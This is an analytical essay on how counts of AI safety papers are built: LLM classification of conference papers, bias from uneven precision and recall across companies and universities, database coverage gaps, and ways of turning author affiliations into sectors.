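The 2026 LessWrong census of conference papers chose its safety papers with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rather than a keyword filter. The model processed the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 main-conference papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper.

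| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024.

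The census team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, but no precision or recall. The early years provide a rough check on false positives. The model accepted only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly accepted 0.3% of that year's papers. The same error rate would account for about 40 of the 999 papers accepted for 2026 (derived). A constant error rate therefore can't explain the growth, though a rising one could explain part of it if more people now mention safety in the abstracts of papers about something else.

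Silva's narrow definition gave a similar trend, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the census. The two corpora differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it is some evidence that language models select a similar amount of research when given similar definitions. It doesn't show that they select the same papers, or that they are equally reliable for companies and universities.

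A language model can also sort only the items it is given. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) used a Gemini model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. The model gave each item a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else, and Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no. An item rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% something else would count as a no, even though safety is its most likely category.

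The bigger problem was missing data. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which Finke's program had not searched. A better language model would not have helped, because it would not have received those posts either. The most surprising result had been a fall in the safety share of Anthropic's posts, and the missing posts could account for some of that fall. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

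Citations can narrow the pool in a similar way. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong user started with about 350 safety papers and collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then selected about 3,000. The user acknowledged that the method favours work close to the starting papers and under-represents anything without an arXiv version. When a reader asked a question, the user found that the database lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. Two missing papers hardly matter among thousands, but a method that follows citations will tend to miss work that companies publish only on their own websites.

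### When missed papers bias the share

Suppose companies wrote a fraction s of the true safety papers and universities wrote the rest. A tool finds a fraction r_I of the company papers and a fraction r_A of the university papers. If it selects nothing by mistake, then:

measured share = (s × r_I) ÷ (s × r_I + (1 − s) × r_A)

When the two recalls are equal, they cancel, and the measured share equals s, whether the tool finds 90% of the papers or 20%. A tool with low recall undercounts the total and, in a small corpus, gives a share that depends more on chance, but on average it misses the same proportion of each sector's papers.

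When the recalls differ, the bias depends only on their ratio. This is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of company papers for each university paper:

measured odds = true odds × (r_I ÷ r_A)

A tool that is twice as likely to find a company paper as a university paper doubles these odds, whatever its overall recall. The table below shows the effect when the true industry share is 30%. The recall figures are illustrative because none of these counts gives recall by sector.

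| Recall for companies | Recall for universities | Overall recall | Measured industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 21% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 36% |

Three of these tools have the same overall recall, but one estimates industry's share correctly, one is nine points too low and one is nine points too high. The tool with the best overall recall is six points off. A company recall of 0.5 is about what the LessWrong reader's complaint would imply for Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, but there is no evidence that recall is that low for company research in general.

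ETO's overall recall of 79.8% is likewise weak evidence about bias. If the true share were 30%, that recall would be compatible with a measured share anywhere from 12% to 38% (derived). The low end is very unlikely, since the classifier would have to find every university paper but only a third of the company papers.

### When wrongly selected papers bias the share

Precision needs its own formula. Let p be the tool's precision, a the companies' share of the papers it selects correctly, and b their share of the papers it selects by mistake:

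measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

ETO's precision is 0.731. If companies wrote 30% of the correctly selected papers and 10% of the mistakenly selected ones, as in the earlier illustration, their measured share would be 0.731 × 30% + 0.269 × 10%, or 24.6%. If they wrote 50% of the mistakenly selected papers instead, it would be 35.4%.

An imperfect tool measures the share correctly only if b equals a, meaning its precision is the same in both sectors. An equal false-positive rate may not be enough. Suppose companies wrote 30% of the true safety papers but only 10% of everything else in the corpus. If a tool wrongly accepts the same fraction of irrelevant papers from each sector, 10% of its false positives will be company papers, and at ETO's precision the measured share will be 24.6% instead of 30%.

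For example, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author from Carnegie Mellon University and 326 with one from Microsoft. If the published precision of 73.1% applied to both, about 472 and 238 of those articles would belong in the category, and Carnegie Mellon would keep its lead of roughly two to one. If the precision were 65% for Carnegie Mellon and 85% for Microsoft, the totals would be about 420 and 277, or roughly three to two. These sector-specific rates are invented, but they are compatible with the published precision.

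Missed papers and wrongly selected papers can bias the measured company share in the same direction or in opposite directions. With recalls of 0.5 for companies and 0.8 for universities, a true share of 30% becomes 21% among the correct selections. Mistaken selections that are 10% company work then lower it to about 18%. With recalls of 0.9 and 0.7 and the same mistaken selections, the final figure is about 29%. This is close to the true share only because two large errors nearly cancel, and they could easily fail to cancel on another corpus.

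### Checking for bias

Overall accuracy, the fraction of all papers a tool classifies correctly, is even less informative than precision or recall, because safety papers are rare. If the LessWrong census counted them correctly, a program that labelled all 55,794 papers "not safety" would be 95.8% accurate (derived).

A useful check has to measure errors separately for each sector. Checking precision takes fairly little work, since someone could read the abstracts of 200 selected company papers and 200 selected university papers. If precision were around 73%, each sample would give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way (derived). That would be enough to detect a difference like that between 65% and 85%.

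Recall is harder to measure because the missed papers are scattered among a huge number of rejected ones. If the census missed 200 safety papers, a random sample of 1,000 rejected papers would contain only about four of them (derived), far too few to compare sectors. It would be more practical to collect lists of papers from company and university safety groups, remove any that don't fit the definition, and count how many of the rest the tool had found. The LessWrong reader did something like this informally for one topic at Google DeepMind. Estimating bias in an industry share would require doing it for several companies and universities, and compiling the lists without using the tool's results.

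## Preprints, peer-reviewed venues and company websites

A sorting tool can select only papers already in the corpus. Alignment researchers publish in an unusual variety of places, and companies and universities don't use them equally. The choice of sources can therefore change industry's measured share before any sorting begins.

| Place | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Papers that reviewers accepted | Rejected papers, and work nobody submitted |
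| Workshops attached to conferences | Narrower or earlier work, usually with lighter review | Work whose authors aimed for the main conference |
| arXiv | Preprints from any sector | Web posts that nobody turned into a paper |
| Company research pages | The company's papers, short updates and posts | Everyone else's work, and any of the company's papers that the page doesn't list |
| Forums such as LessWrong | Arguments and early results | In many cases, the author's employer |

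### Anthropic's missing papers

Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, but it had none from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's research from its website. They did the same for OpenAI, whose papers can be sparse in OpenAlex, but not for Meta. They acknowledge that this probably understates the companies' research.

In Strauss and colleagues' data, the company share of safety papers was 36.8%, and Anthropic had 62 papers on all subjects. If all 62 concerned safety, leaving them out would cut the company share to 30.6%. If half did, the share would be 33.8% (both derived). These estimates are rough because the study gives two different totals for all company papers, 1,527 in one table and 1,272 in another.

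The same omission would hardly affect a count of all generative-AI research, where the company share would fall from 29.9% to 29.1% (derived). Anthropic is a small publisher overall, but it may account for a sixth or more of the companies' safety papers.

Other databases have the same gap. ETO's *Anthropic* page lists nine AI articles from the company between 2014 and 2024, four of them on safety, even though ETO combines OpenAlex with four other sources. The 2026 census of conference papers found 51 accepted safety papers with an Anthropic author at just three conferences, although its period extends two years later.

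In many cases OpenAlex probably has the paper but doesn't link it to the company. It includes most arXiv papers, and Anthropic's researchers often post there. According to OpenAlex's *Institutions* page, every institution in the database corresponds to a record in ROR, so a young company can't receive credit until ROR lists it. A missing link can distort the measure of industry's share more than a missing paper can. If Anthropic and Berkeley researchers write a paper together and OpenAlex recognises only Berkeley, the paper is counted as university work.

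OpenAlex's coverage also varies by year. Miura (2025), an OpenAlex user, compared it with several preprint servers and found that it had over 98% of the papers on most of them but lacked about 24% of arXiv's computer-science papers. The missing papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspected this was because arXiv only began assigning DOIs, the permanent identifiers databases use to track papers, in 2022. An apparent surge in preprints after 2021 could therefore be partly due to better coverage.

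Affiliations can also disappear from a database. OpenAlex moved to a new version in November 2025, and Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, analysed more than 13 million journal articles to find out why fewer of them now had affiliations. The main cause was probably that publishers supplied too little information, though the move itself seems to have caused technical problems. Jahn's *Decrease in affiliation metadata* (2025), a post on the OpenAlex user forum, reports that the worst case was Elsevier, the largest publisher, with affiliations for only around 6% of its 2025 articles in the new version. Repeating an OpenAlex count after the move could therefore give a different industry share for the same papers.

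### Conferences, journals and workshops

The best evidence on how much the venue matters comes from natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, downloaded the papers in the field's main public archive and used a list of name patterns to identify company affiliations. Of the 58,687 papers in their final set, which covered all subjects, 27.65% had at least one company author and 2.68% had only company authors.

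| Venue | Kind | Papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP | Leading conference | 35% |
| ACL | Leading conference | 32% |
| TACL | Journal | 32% |
| NAACL | North American conference | 30% |
| AACL | Asia-Pacific conference | 30% |
| ANLP | Applied conference, discontinued after 2000 | 27% |
| WMT | Machine-translation conference | 27% |
| CoNLL | Conference on language learning | 26% |
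| IWSLT | Conference on translating speech | 26% |
| EACL | European conference | 24% |
| Computational Linguistics | Journal | 23% |
| SemEval | Workshop for testing language systems | 21% |
| StarSem | Conference on meaning | 19% |
| Other workshops | | 18% |

Counting only EMNLP papers would turn up company authors about twice as often as counting only workshop papers. The two kinds of venue began to diverge in 2016, mainly because company papers at EMNLP increased sharply.

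Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that company papers may be better or broader in scope, or that companies may simply prefer the big conferences. Subject matter may be a third explanation. TACL and Computational Linguistics are both peer-reviewed journals, but 32% of TACL papers have company authors, compared with 23% in Computational Linguistics, which publishes more traditional linguistic work. Region seems to matter less than Bosten and Kleinberg suggest. In their table, the North American and Asia-Pacific conferences both have 30% company papers, although they write that the North American conference attracts far more than the European and Asia-Pacific ones.

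They left out 3,687 papers with missing or garbled affiliations, which could also have affected the result. The overall figure would be 31.9% if all of these papers had company authors and 26.0% if none did (derived), a much narrower range than the gap between venues.

The conference census leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where, by its own account, a large part of safety research appears. It therefore presents its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole safety field. Of its 2,328 safety papers, only nine were about control, meaning ways to stop an untrusted model from doing damage, and only five were about models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

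The net effect of these omissions on industry's share is unclear. Leaving out reports and posts on company websites lowers the share, but leaving out workshops raises it if safety research resembles language processing, where workshops have a smaller share of company papers.

### arXiv papers without a known employer

Using preprints avoids having to choose between venues, but arXiv doesn't reliably list authors' employers. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) had to reconstruct affiliations for about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category. Most of these papers have nothing to do with alignment.

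They looked up each paper in OpenAlex and, if it wasn't there, took its affiliations from arXiv's web version. A language model then sorted the papers into university, company, mixed and unknown. If the model couldn't identify any institution, a second step inferred one from the authors' email addresses, such as Boston University from "bu.edu". In a check of 100 papers, the email step raised accuracy from 87% to 93%.

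More than a third of the 2025 papers still had no known affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 such papers from each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions. The last two columns below, which are derived, give the share of papers with at least one company author before and after that adjustment.

| Year | University only | Company only | Mixed | Unknown | Company share, known papers | Company share, adjusted |
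|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 38% | 36% |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 39% | 35% |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 37% | 32% |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 36% | 35% |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 35% | 36% |

Company participation falls by about three percentage points over the period if the unknown papers are ignored, but ends almost exactly where it started after the adjustment. A sample of 50 is too small to show whether participation fell, since the adjusted figure for 2025 has a margin of error of about five points either way (derived). The dip in 2023 could easily be due to chance, because that year's sample happened to contain unusually few company papers.

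A more serious problem is that the later steps can't correct a partial record. If OpenAlex recognises a paper's university but not its company, the paper counts as university work, and the email step never runs because the paper already has an institution. Reading a sample of the unknown papers doesn't reveal this error, since the paper isn't among them. The true company share could therefore be higher than either column shows.

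Data on the newest papers are the least reliable. Only 12 of more than 3,000 papers from December 2025 were classified as mixed, compared with the usual 15% to 25%, and Maganur and Kejriwal treat that month's data as incomplete. ETO warns that its most recent two years may also be missing a material amount of data.

Maganur and Kejriwal also found that mixed papers were only about a quarter to a third as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random. They take this as a sign of a divide between universities and companies. The evidence is weak, because people in any field write mostly with colleagues at their own institution, and a comparison with random teams doesn't account for that.

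### When a post counts as a paper

Collecting research from company websites helps with the missing papers, but it requires deciding which items on the site count as papers. Strauss and colleagues counted all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including research blog posts. They excluded product promotions, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards, the documents in which a company describes a model and the tests it ran before release. A short post with one experiment could therefore count as a full paper, even though a long account of safety testing in a system card was excluded.

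These decisions affect companies differently because the companies have different publishing habits. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke wrote that the analysis's biggest fault was treating blog posts and papers as equal units. An entry in DeepMind's index of papers is quite different from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to demand more of a post than Anthropic does. A reader added that DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work.

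If a third of Anthropic's 62 items in Strauss and colleagues' data were short safety updates, dropping them would lower the company share of safety papers from 36.8% to about 35% (derived). The change is small, but a company that began posting every minor result could raise the share by several points without doing more research.

University researchers also write short updates on personal pages and forums, but Strauss and colleagues didn't collect those. A fair count would apply the same test to everyone, such as requiring each item to describe a method and report a result. Forum posts would be difficult to count this way because people often write under pseudonyms and rarely state an affiliation.

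### Two versions of one paper

If reviewers accept the invented paper by Alvarez, Brandt, Chen and Dube, a corpus that draws on several sources will contain both the preprint and the conference version, which then need to be merged. ETO treats two records as the same article if they agree on at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI. Agreement on one of these is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical.

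When ETO merges versions of a paper, it keeps the earliest year but the latest title and abstract. Suppose a team posts a paper in 2022 about making a chatbot more helpful, then rewrites the abstract around alignment for publication in 2024. ETO's topic classifier would use the new abstract, and the paper would count as safety research from 2022.

When a paper has more than one venue, ETO lists the one that comes last alphabetically, a choice it describes as semi-arbitrary. A paper on arXiv and at NeurIPS would be listed under NeurIPS, but a paper on arXiv and at AAAI, another large AI conference, would be listed under arXiv. Using this field to select peer-reviewed work would therefore miss some of it.

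Affiliations are harder to reconcile. If Chen left the nonprofit institute for a company before the conference, the two versions might name different employers. ETO pools the authors from all sources and then removes duplicates by name, organisation and identifier, so Chen could end up with both affiliations. Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version, which would list Chen under the company alone. Keeping that version would also tend to give papers later dates than ETO's method does.

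Strauss and colleagues removed duplicates by title, which fails if the authors change the title. Titles change fairly often. The compilers of the conference census couldn't retrieve 45 papers from ICML 2026 because their titles had changed so much between submission and publication. OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, for example, is missing from the data of Strauss and colleagues, who had only an earlier version with a different title and no citations attached.

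Failed merges can also distort the industry share, because a paper with two versions may count twice while a post on a company website counts once. With 300 company papers and 700 university papers, the share is 30%. If 5% of the university papers and none of the company papers counted twice, the share would fall to 29% (derived). For a count of papers, this effect is small compared with that of leaving out Anthropic.

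### Research that companies don't publish

No corpus includes work that a company withholds. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) mentions an April 2025 report that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was holding back some strategically sensitive generative-AI papers for six months. If companies produce 300 papers and universities 700, and the companies withhold 100 of theirs, the measured industry share falls from 30% to 22% (derived), even though the amount of research is unchanged.

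A delay can have a similar effect even if every paper eventually comes out. Suppose both sectors' output doubles each year, which is roughly how fast safety papers at the three large conferences grew between 2024 and 2025. If all company papers came out six months late, they would be counted alongside many more university papers, and a true company share of 30% would appear as about 23% for as long as that growth continued (derived). DeepMind's rule covers only some papers at one company, so its actual effect must be far smaller.

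It isn't clear how much safety research companies hold back. One reader of Finke's analysis argued that the leading companies rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, but that many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, secrecy affects industry's share of safety papers less than its share of all AI papers. Companies would also look more devoted to safety than they are, because safety papers would be a large part of what they still published. But Finke reports that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder than before to get permission to publish. His evidence is second-hand, from personal acquaintances, but it suggests that safety work isn't exempt from this secrecy.

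For AI as a whole, the number of papers companies publish is a poor guide to how much research they do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. A 2026 study looked at AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. According to a news report reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily, it found that more than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and that together the unicorns accounted for one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

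### Choosing the institutions first

Strauss and colleagues chose their five companies and six universities in advance, for their research contributions. This keeps the work manageable and is sensible for comparing particular institutions, but it makes industry's share depend on how many companies and universities are on the list. The figures below are derived from their counts of all generative-AI papers, with credit divided among authors.

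| List of institutions | Company share |
|---|---|
| Five companies and six universities | 30% |
| Without Carnegie Mellon | 36% |
| Without Google DeepMind | 13% |
| With six more universities of the same average size | 18% |

The last row matters most. The five companies may well include most of the large corporate publishers in this field, but the six universities are a small fraction of the hundreds that publish AI research. A longer list would therefore tend to add more university papers than company papers. The short list is probably a major reason why these figures are so much higher than ETO's.

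The list affects the measured industry share even within the papers it selects. The 1,178 safety papers carry 1,178 units of credit, but the eleven institutions hold only 693 of them. The other two-fifths belongs to co-authors elsewhere, who are left out of the 36.8% figure. The five companies have about 22% of all the credit (derived). Some of the co-authors elsewhere work for other companies, so the full industry share of these papers is somewhat higher than 22%, but probably well below 36.8%.

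A fixed list drawn up in 2020 would also have left out Anthropic, which didn't yet exist. A list drawn up today favours the companies that succeeded, so applying it to earlier years will tend to make industry's share rise as those companies grow.

### Whether to require peer review

Counting only peer-reviewed papers would remove many of these difficulties. Reviewers set a minimum standard, so a short update can't count as much as a finished study. A company that publishes on its own website sets its own standard. Reviewers also read anonymous copies, so they have less opportunity to favour a famous company.

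The objection to counting only accepted papers is that the count would miss good company research that was never submitted for peer review. University researchers need accepted papers for their degrees and careers, whereas a company team can put a result on its website the week it is finished and lose little by skipping review.

In language processing, company authors are most common at the selective conferences and least common at workshops, the opposite of what one would expect if peer review kept companies out. About 35% of the AI papers on arXiv in 2024 had a company author, as did more than a third of the papers that Bosten and Kleinberg counted for that year. The fields are not identical, but there is no sign that requiring peer review greatly changes industry's share of AI research in general.

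The objection is stronger for alignment, because so much depends on a few companies with unusual publishing habits. Their researchers do get safety papers accepted, but often as co-authors of work that others lead, as Google DeepMind's did in the conference census. A peer-reviewed corpus therefore includes much of their work with outsiders but may miss much of what they do on their own, including the interpretability work that Anthropic publishes on its own site.

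Requiring peer review is reasonable for measuring who writes the vetted literature, but it excludes too much for measuring who does alignment research. For that purpose, it would be better to include preprints and company posts that meet a common standard, and to report each source separately. Reporting the sources separately in Strauss and colleagues' data would show how much of the 36.8% came from two companies' websites.

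## Turning an affiliation line into a sector

The next step after selecting the papers is to work out what kind of organisation each author belongs to. Authors write their affiliations for human readers, in many different forms. Yamauchi and Katsurai had to interpret them for 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, from 2010 to 2023. They worked from the PDFs because databases omitted many of these papers or their affiliations.

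### From the title page to a label

One of their examples is a line from the statistics and actuarial science department at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their method would turn it into a sector label in three steps:

1. GROBID, a program that extracts text from scientific PDFs, copies the line as a single string. The department, university and street address run together, with no comma between "Actuarial Science" and "University of Waterloo".
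2. S2AFF, a name-matching tool, picks out the part that looks like an institution's name, compares it with the names in ROR and scores the best match. If the score is above 0.9, ROR's name replaces the string. Otherwise the string stays as it is.
3. ROR gives the organisation's type, which for a university is Education. ROR's other types are Healthcare, Company, Archive, Nonprofit, Government, Facility and Other. Only Company counts as industry, so Waterloo is academic.

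GROBID produced 25,581 different affiliation strings. S2AFF matched 22,408 of them (88%) to 2,648 organisations, so each matched organisation appeared in about eight forms on average (derived).

Yamauchi and Katsurai ran three automatic methods on the other 3,173 strings. The first looked up the name in an existing list of institutions. Names not on the list were labelled academic if they contained a fragment such as "Universi", "Academ" or "Dept." and industry otherwise. The second searched for the name on Google and checked whether any of the top three results had an address with ".edu", ".ac" or ".gov". The third was a classifier trained on 31,785 names that already had a ROR type. Only 4% of those names were companies, so a program that labelled every name academic would have been right 96% of the time (derived). Given one company and one academic institution, however, the classifier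 would rank them correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

When all three methods agreed, Yamauchi and Katsurai accepted the result. The methods disagreed on 1,842 names, more than half of the unmatched strings. Four people spent about 35 hours checking these by opening the PDFs and searching the web, which works out to a little over a minute per name.

The methods can also agree on a wrong answer. Chen's nonprofit institute from the invented paper counts as academic if ROR lists it as a nonprofit. But if ROR doesn't list it, its name contains none of the academic fragments, and its web address ends in ".org", the first two methods will probably call it industry. A person will then check it only if the classifier disagrees.

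Many affiliations have no ROR match. COMET (2026), a project to improve open data about research, used a small language model to extract affiliations from about 2.8 million arXiv papers. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reports that this was the first open set of affiliations for all of arXiv. The set contains 12.1 million author-affiliation pairs, and 75.8% of them match a ROR entry. The other 2.9 million or so (derived) have no ROR type, but they keep their original text, so someone could classify those organisations by hand or with name patterns.

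ETO says it takes an organisation's type from ROR and leaves the type blank if ROR has no entry for it. A new company can therefore appear by name in ETO's data without being counted as a company.

### Organisations that are hard to place

Matching an affiliation to the right institution doesn't settle which sector a nonprofit or a state laboratory belongs to. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read the affiliations on 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading language-processing conference. They grouped government institutes with universities because both tend to serve the general public, but kept nonprofits separate. Other studies classify these institutions differently.

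| Organisation | Yamauchi and Katsurai | ETO | Bosten and Kleinberg | Aitken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit institute | Academic | Nonprofit | Non-industry | Nonprofit |
| Government laboratory | Academic | Government | Non-industry | Academic |
| Company without a ROR entry | Three methods, then a person if they disagree | No type | Industry if its name fits a pattern | Industry |

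Counting nonprofits as industry would have raised industry's share of the 100 EMNLP papers only modestly, from 44% to 50%. Of these papers, 44 had a company author, 6 had a nonprofit author but no company author, and 50 had only academic or government authors. The effect could easily be larger in alignment research, where nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do a good deal of the work.

A fixed list of names can put similar institutions in different sectors. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 for 16 academic terms and 34 industry terms. To avoid cherry-picking, they used only names that had appeared in earlier analyses of these conferences. Their industry list includes Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, but their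 academic list includes two other national institutes, France's INRIA and Japan's RIKEN. Canada's Vector Institute and Mila are both nonprofits with close ties to universities, but Vector is on the industry list and Mila is on the academic one.

Many Vector researchers are also professors, so a paper written by a Toronto professor alone would count as a collaboration between industry and academia if the professor listed both affiliations. Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of such papers rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. Vector opened in 2017, in the middle of the period they studied, so it may account for a little of that rise.

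Company-funded institutes are similarly hard to classify. The Toyota Technological Institute is a university founded with Toyota's money. Hagendorff and Meding's search would count it as industry because "Toyota" is one of their search terms. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), a study of companies' presence in language-processing research, lists it as a university. The second choice is better for counting researchers by employer, since the institute's professors don't work for a carmaker. Someone studying corporate influence might still want to record where the endowment came from.

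OpenAI is hard to classify because it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit company under nonprofit control in 2019. Bosten and Kleinberg count it as industry in every year. A database that stores one type per organisation also ignores the change, because it gives an OpenAI paper from 2017 whatever type OpenAI has now. OpenAI isn't on Hagendorff and Meding's list, so its joint papers with universities would count as purely academic, and papers it wrote alone would be among the roughly 10% that matched no term.

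### Three counts for 2022

Three studies of language-processing research show how much such choices can change the industry share. All three use the any-author rule and give a figure for 2022. They cover language processing as a whole, so their percentages are not estimates for alignment research.

| | Abdalla and colleagues | Bosten and Kleinberg | Aitken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a company author | 14% | 36% | 44% |
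| Papers | The field's main archive | Official venues in the same archive | 100 papers from one conference |
| What counts as a company | The 100 largest technology firms on a stock-exchange list | Brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" | Any for-profit organisation, judged by a reader |
| Papers without a usable affiliation | Stay in the total | Left out | None reported |

The two higher figures are compatible. A random sample of 100 papers has a margin of error of about ten points, so the true share at EMNLP 2022 was probably between 34% and 54%. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data for all years, EMNLP's share is about seven points above the average for the whole archive. Subtracting seven points from 44% gives 37%, almost exactly their figure for 2022, though with such a small sample the close agreement is partly luck.

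The 14% is much harder to reconcile with the 36%, because both come from the same archive. Timing explains a little of the difference. Abdalla and colleagues collected their data between August and October, before EMNLP 2022 took place in December. If EMNLP papers made up a fifth of the year's total and a quarter of them named a listed company, including them would have raised the 14% to about 16% (derived).

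The short list of companies explains more. It left out private companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, and many smaller firms. Abdalla and colleagues chose it because they wanted a list that others could reproduce, and adding companies by hand would have introduced their own preferences.

The list probably can't explain the whole gap, though. If 36% is right, the list alone would produce a figure of 16% only if the listed companies appeared on about 44% of company papers (derived). A separate check suggests they appear on more. Abdalla and colleagues drew one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, another leading conference, and looked up 681 of them online. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Tencent employed 47% of those who worked in industry (derived), and the list also includes IBM, Alibaba, Baidu and Salesforce. If listed companies appeared on 70% of company papers, the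 search must have missed more than a third of the listed companies' papers for some other reason (derived). This estimate is rough because the biggest companies may be more prominent at ACL than at smaller venues.

Missing affiliations are the most likely reason the industry share came out low. Abdalla and colleagues extracted 23,606 affiliations from 78,187 papers. If that figure counts each organisation once per paper, at least 70% of the papers had no recognised affiliation (derived). Much of the loss must be in older papers, since the archive goes back to 1965 and scanned pages are hard to convert to text. The rate for 2022 was presumably lower. False matches would have raised the industry share. For example, the published search pattern for Meta tolerates two wrong letters, enough to match the word "data".

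The ACL check is also good evidence that 14% is too low for the leading conferences. The check drew authors at random, and 30% of them worked in industry. The share of papers with at least one company author should be higher, because a random draw will often pick a university author from a paper that also has company authors. Hand checks also contain errors. When another person repeated 20 of the searches, the two searchers agreed on the author's current company in only 85% of cases. They disagreed mostly because one had found information that the other had missed. The table of company names for this check also includes the Allen Institute for AI, which is a nonprofit.

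Mixing these methods can create a false trend. Aitken and colleagues write that EMNLP's industry share rose from 24% in 2019–2021 to 44% in 2022, and they see this as support for the growth Abdalla and colleagues found. But the earlier figure comes from the automatic search for 100 companies, and the later one from people reading title pages. Part of the 20-point rise must therefore come from the change of method, though industry's presence at EMNLP did grow over those years.

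### Papers with no affiliation

A paper without a recognised affiliation can't add to the industry count, but it may still add to the total. If a fraction m of the papers lack affiliations, and companies have a share s of the rest, then:

measured share = (1 − m) × s

Suppose a count covers 1,000 papers and 300 of them have no affiliation data. Of the other 700, 210 (30%) have a company author. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 21%, which is the true share only if none of the 300 has a company author. If all 300 did, the true share would be 51%.

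Leaving these papers out, as Bosten and Kleinberg did, gives 30%. This is usually the better estimate, but it assumes that companies wrote the same proportion of the missing papers as of the others. The actual proportion may be higher or lower. A database that doesn't recognise start-ups will lose company papers in particular. A database that lacks affiliations for a journal publisher may lose mostly university papers, and leaving those out would make the industry share too high.

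Missing affiliations are a bigger problem for trends, because the share of articles without them changes from year to year. Jahn found that in OpenAlex's September 2025 data, 95% of the journal articles from 2023 had an institution, compared with 61% of those from 2025. If companies' true share stayed at 30% and articles without an institution were kept in the total, the measured share would fall from 28.5% for 2023 to about 18% for 2025 (derived). Jahn studied only journals, so the amount of missing data may differ for alignment papers.

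### How ETO's data give 3%

ETO credits an article to every organisation with at least one author on it. Articles without affiliations count towards ETO's overall totals but can be missing from its country and organisation counts. Its AI safety data for 2019–2024 don't include an industry share, but the country figures make it possible to estimate one. ETO lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total. That implies a total of about 56,300 articles, or between 55,000 and 57,700 allowing for rounding. China's 6,772 articles, given as 12%, imply nearly the same total.

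| Company | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | 363 |
| Microsoft | 326 |
| IBM | 241 |
| Amazon | 194 |
| Tencent | 162 |
| Alibaba | 125 |
| Meta | 124 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 |
| Nvidia | 83 |
| Baidu | 76 |

These add up to 1,787 credits, or 3.2% of the estimated total (derived). An article shared by two of these companies counts twice, so the ten companies have slightly fewer than 1,787 distinct articles.

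The 3% figure understates industry's whole share because it leaves out every company below tenth place. ETO also doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent, so an article from "Google Cloud Services" may not count towards Google's total.

Missing affiliations probably lower it further. The ten leading countries have 31,796 credits between them, which leaves at least 24,500 articles without an author from any of the ten (derived). Other countries can't plausibly account for all of these. Japan is tenth with 931 articles, so filling the gap would take at least 27 more countries with as many articles as Japan and none in common. Many articles must therefore have no country recorded, and most of those probably have no organisation recorded either.

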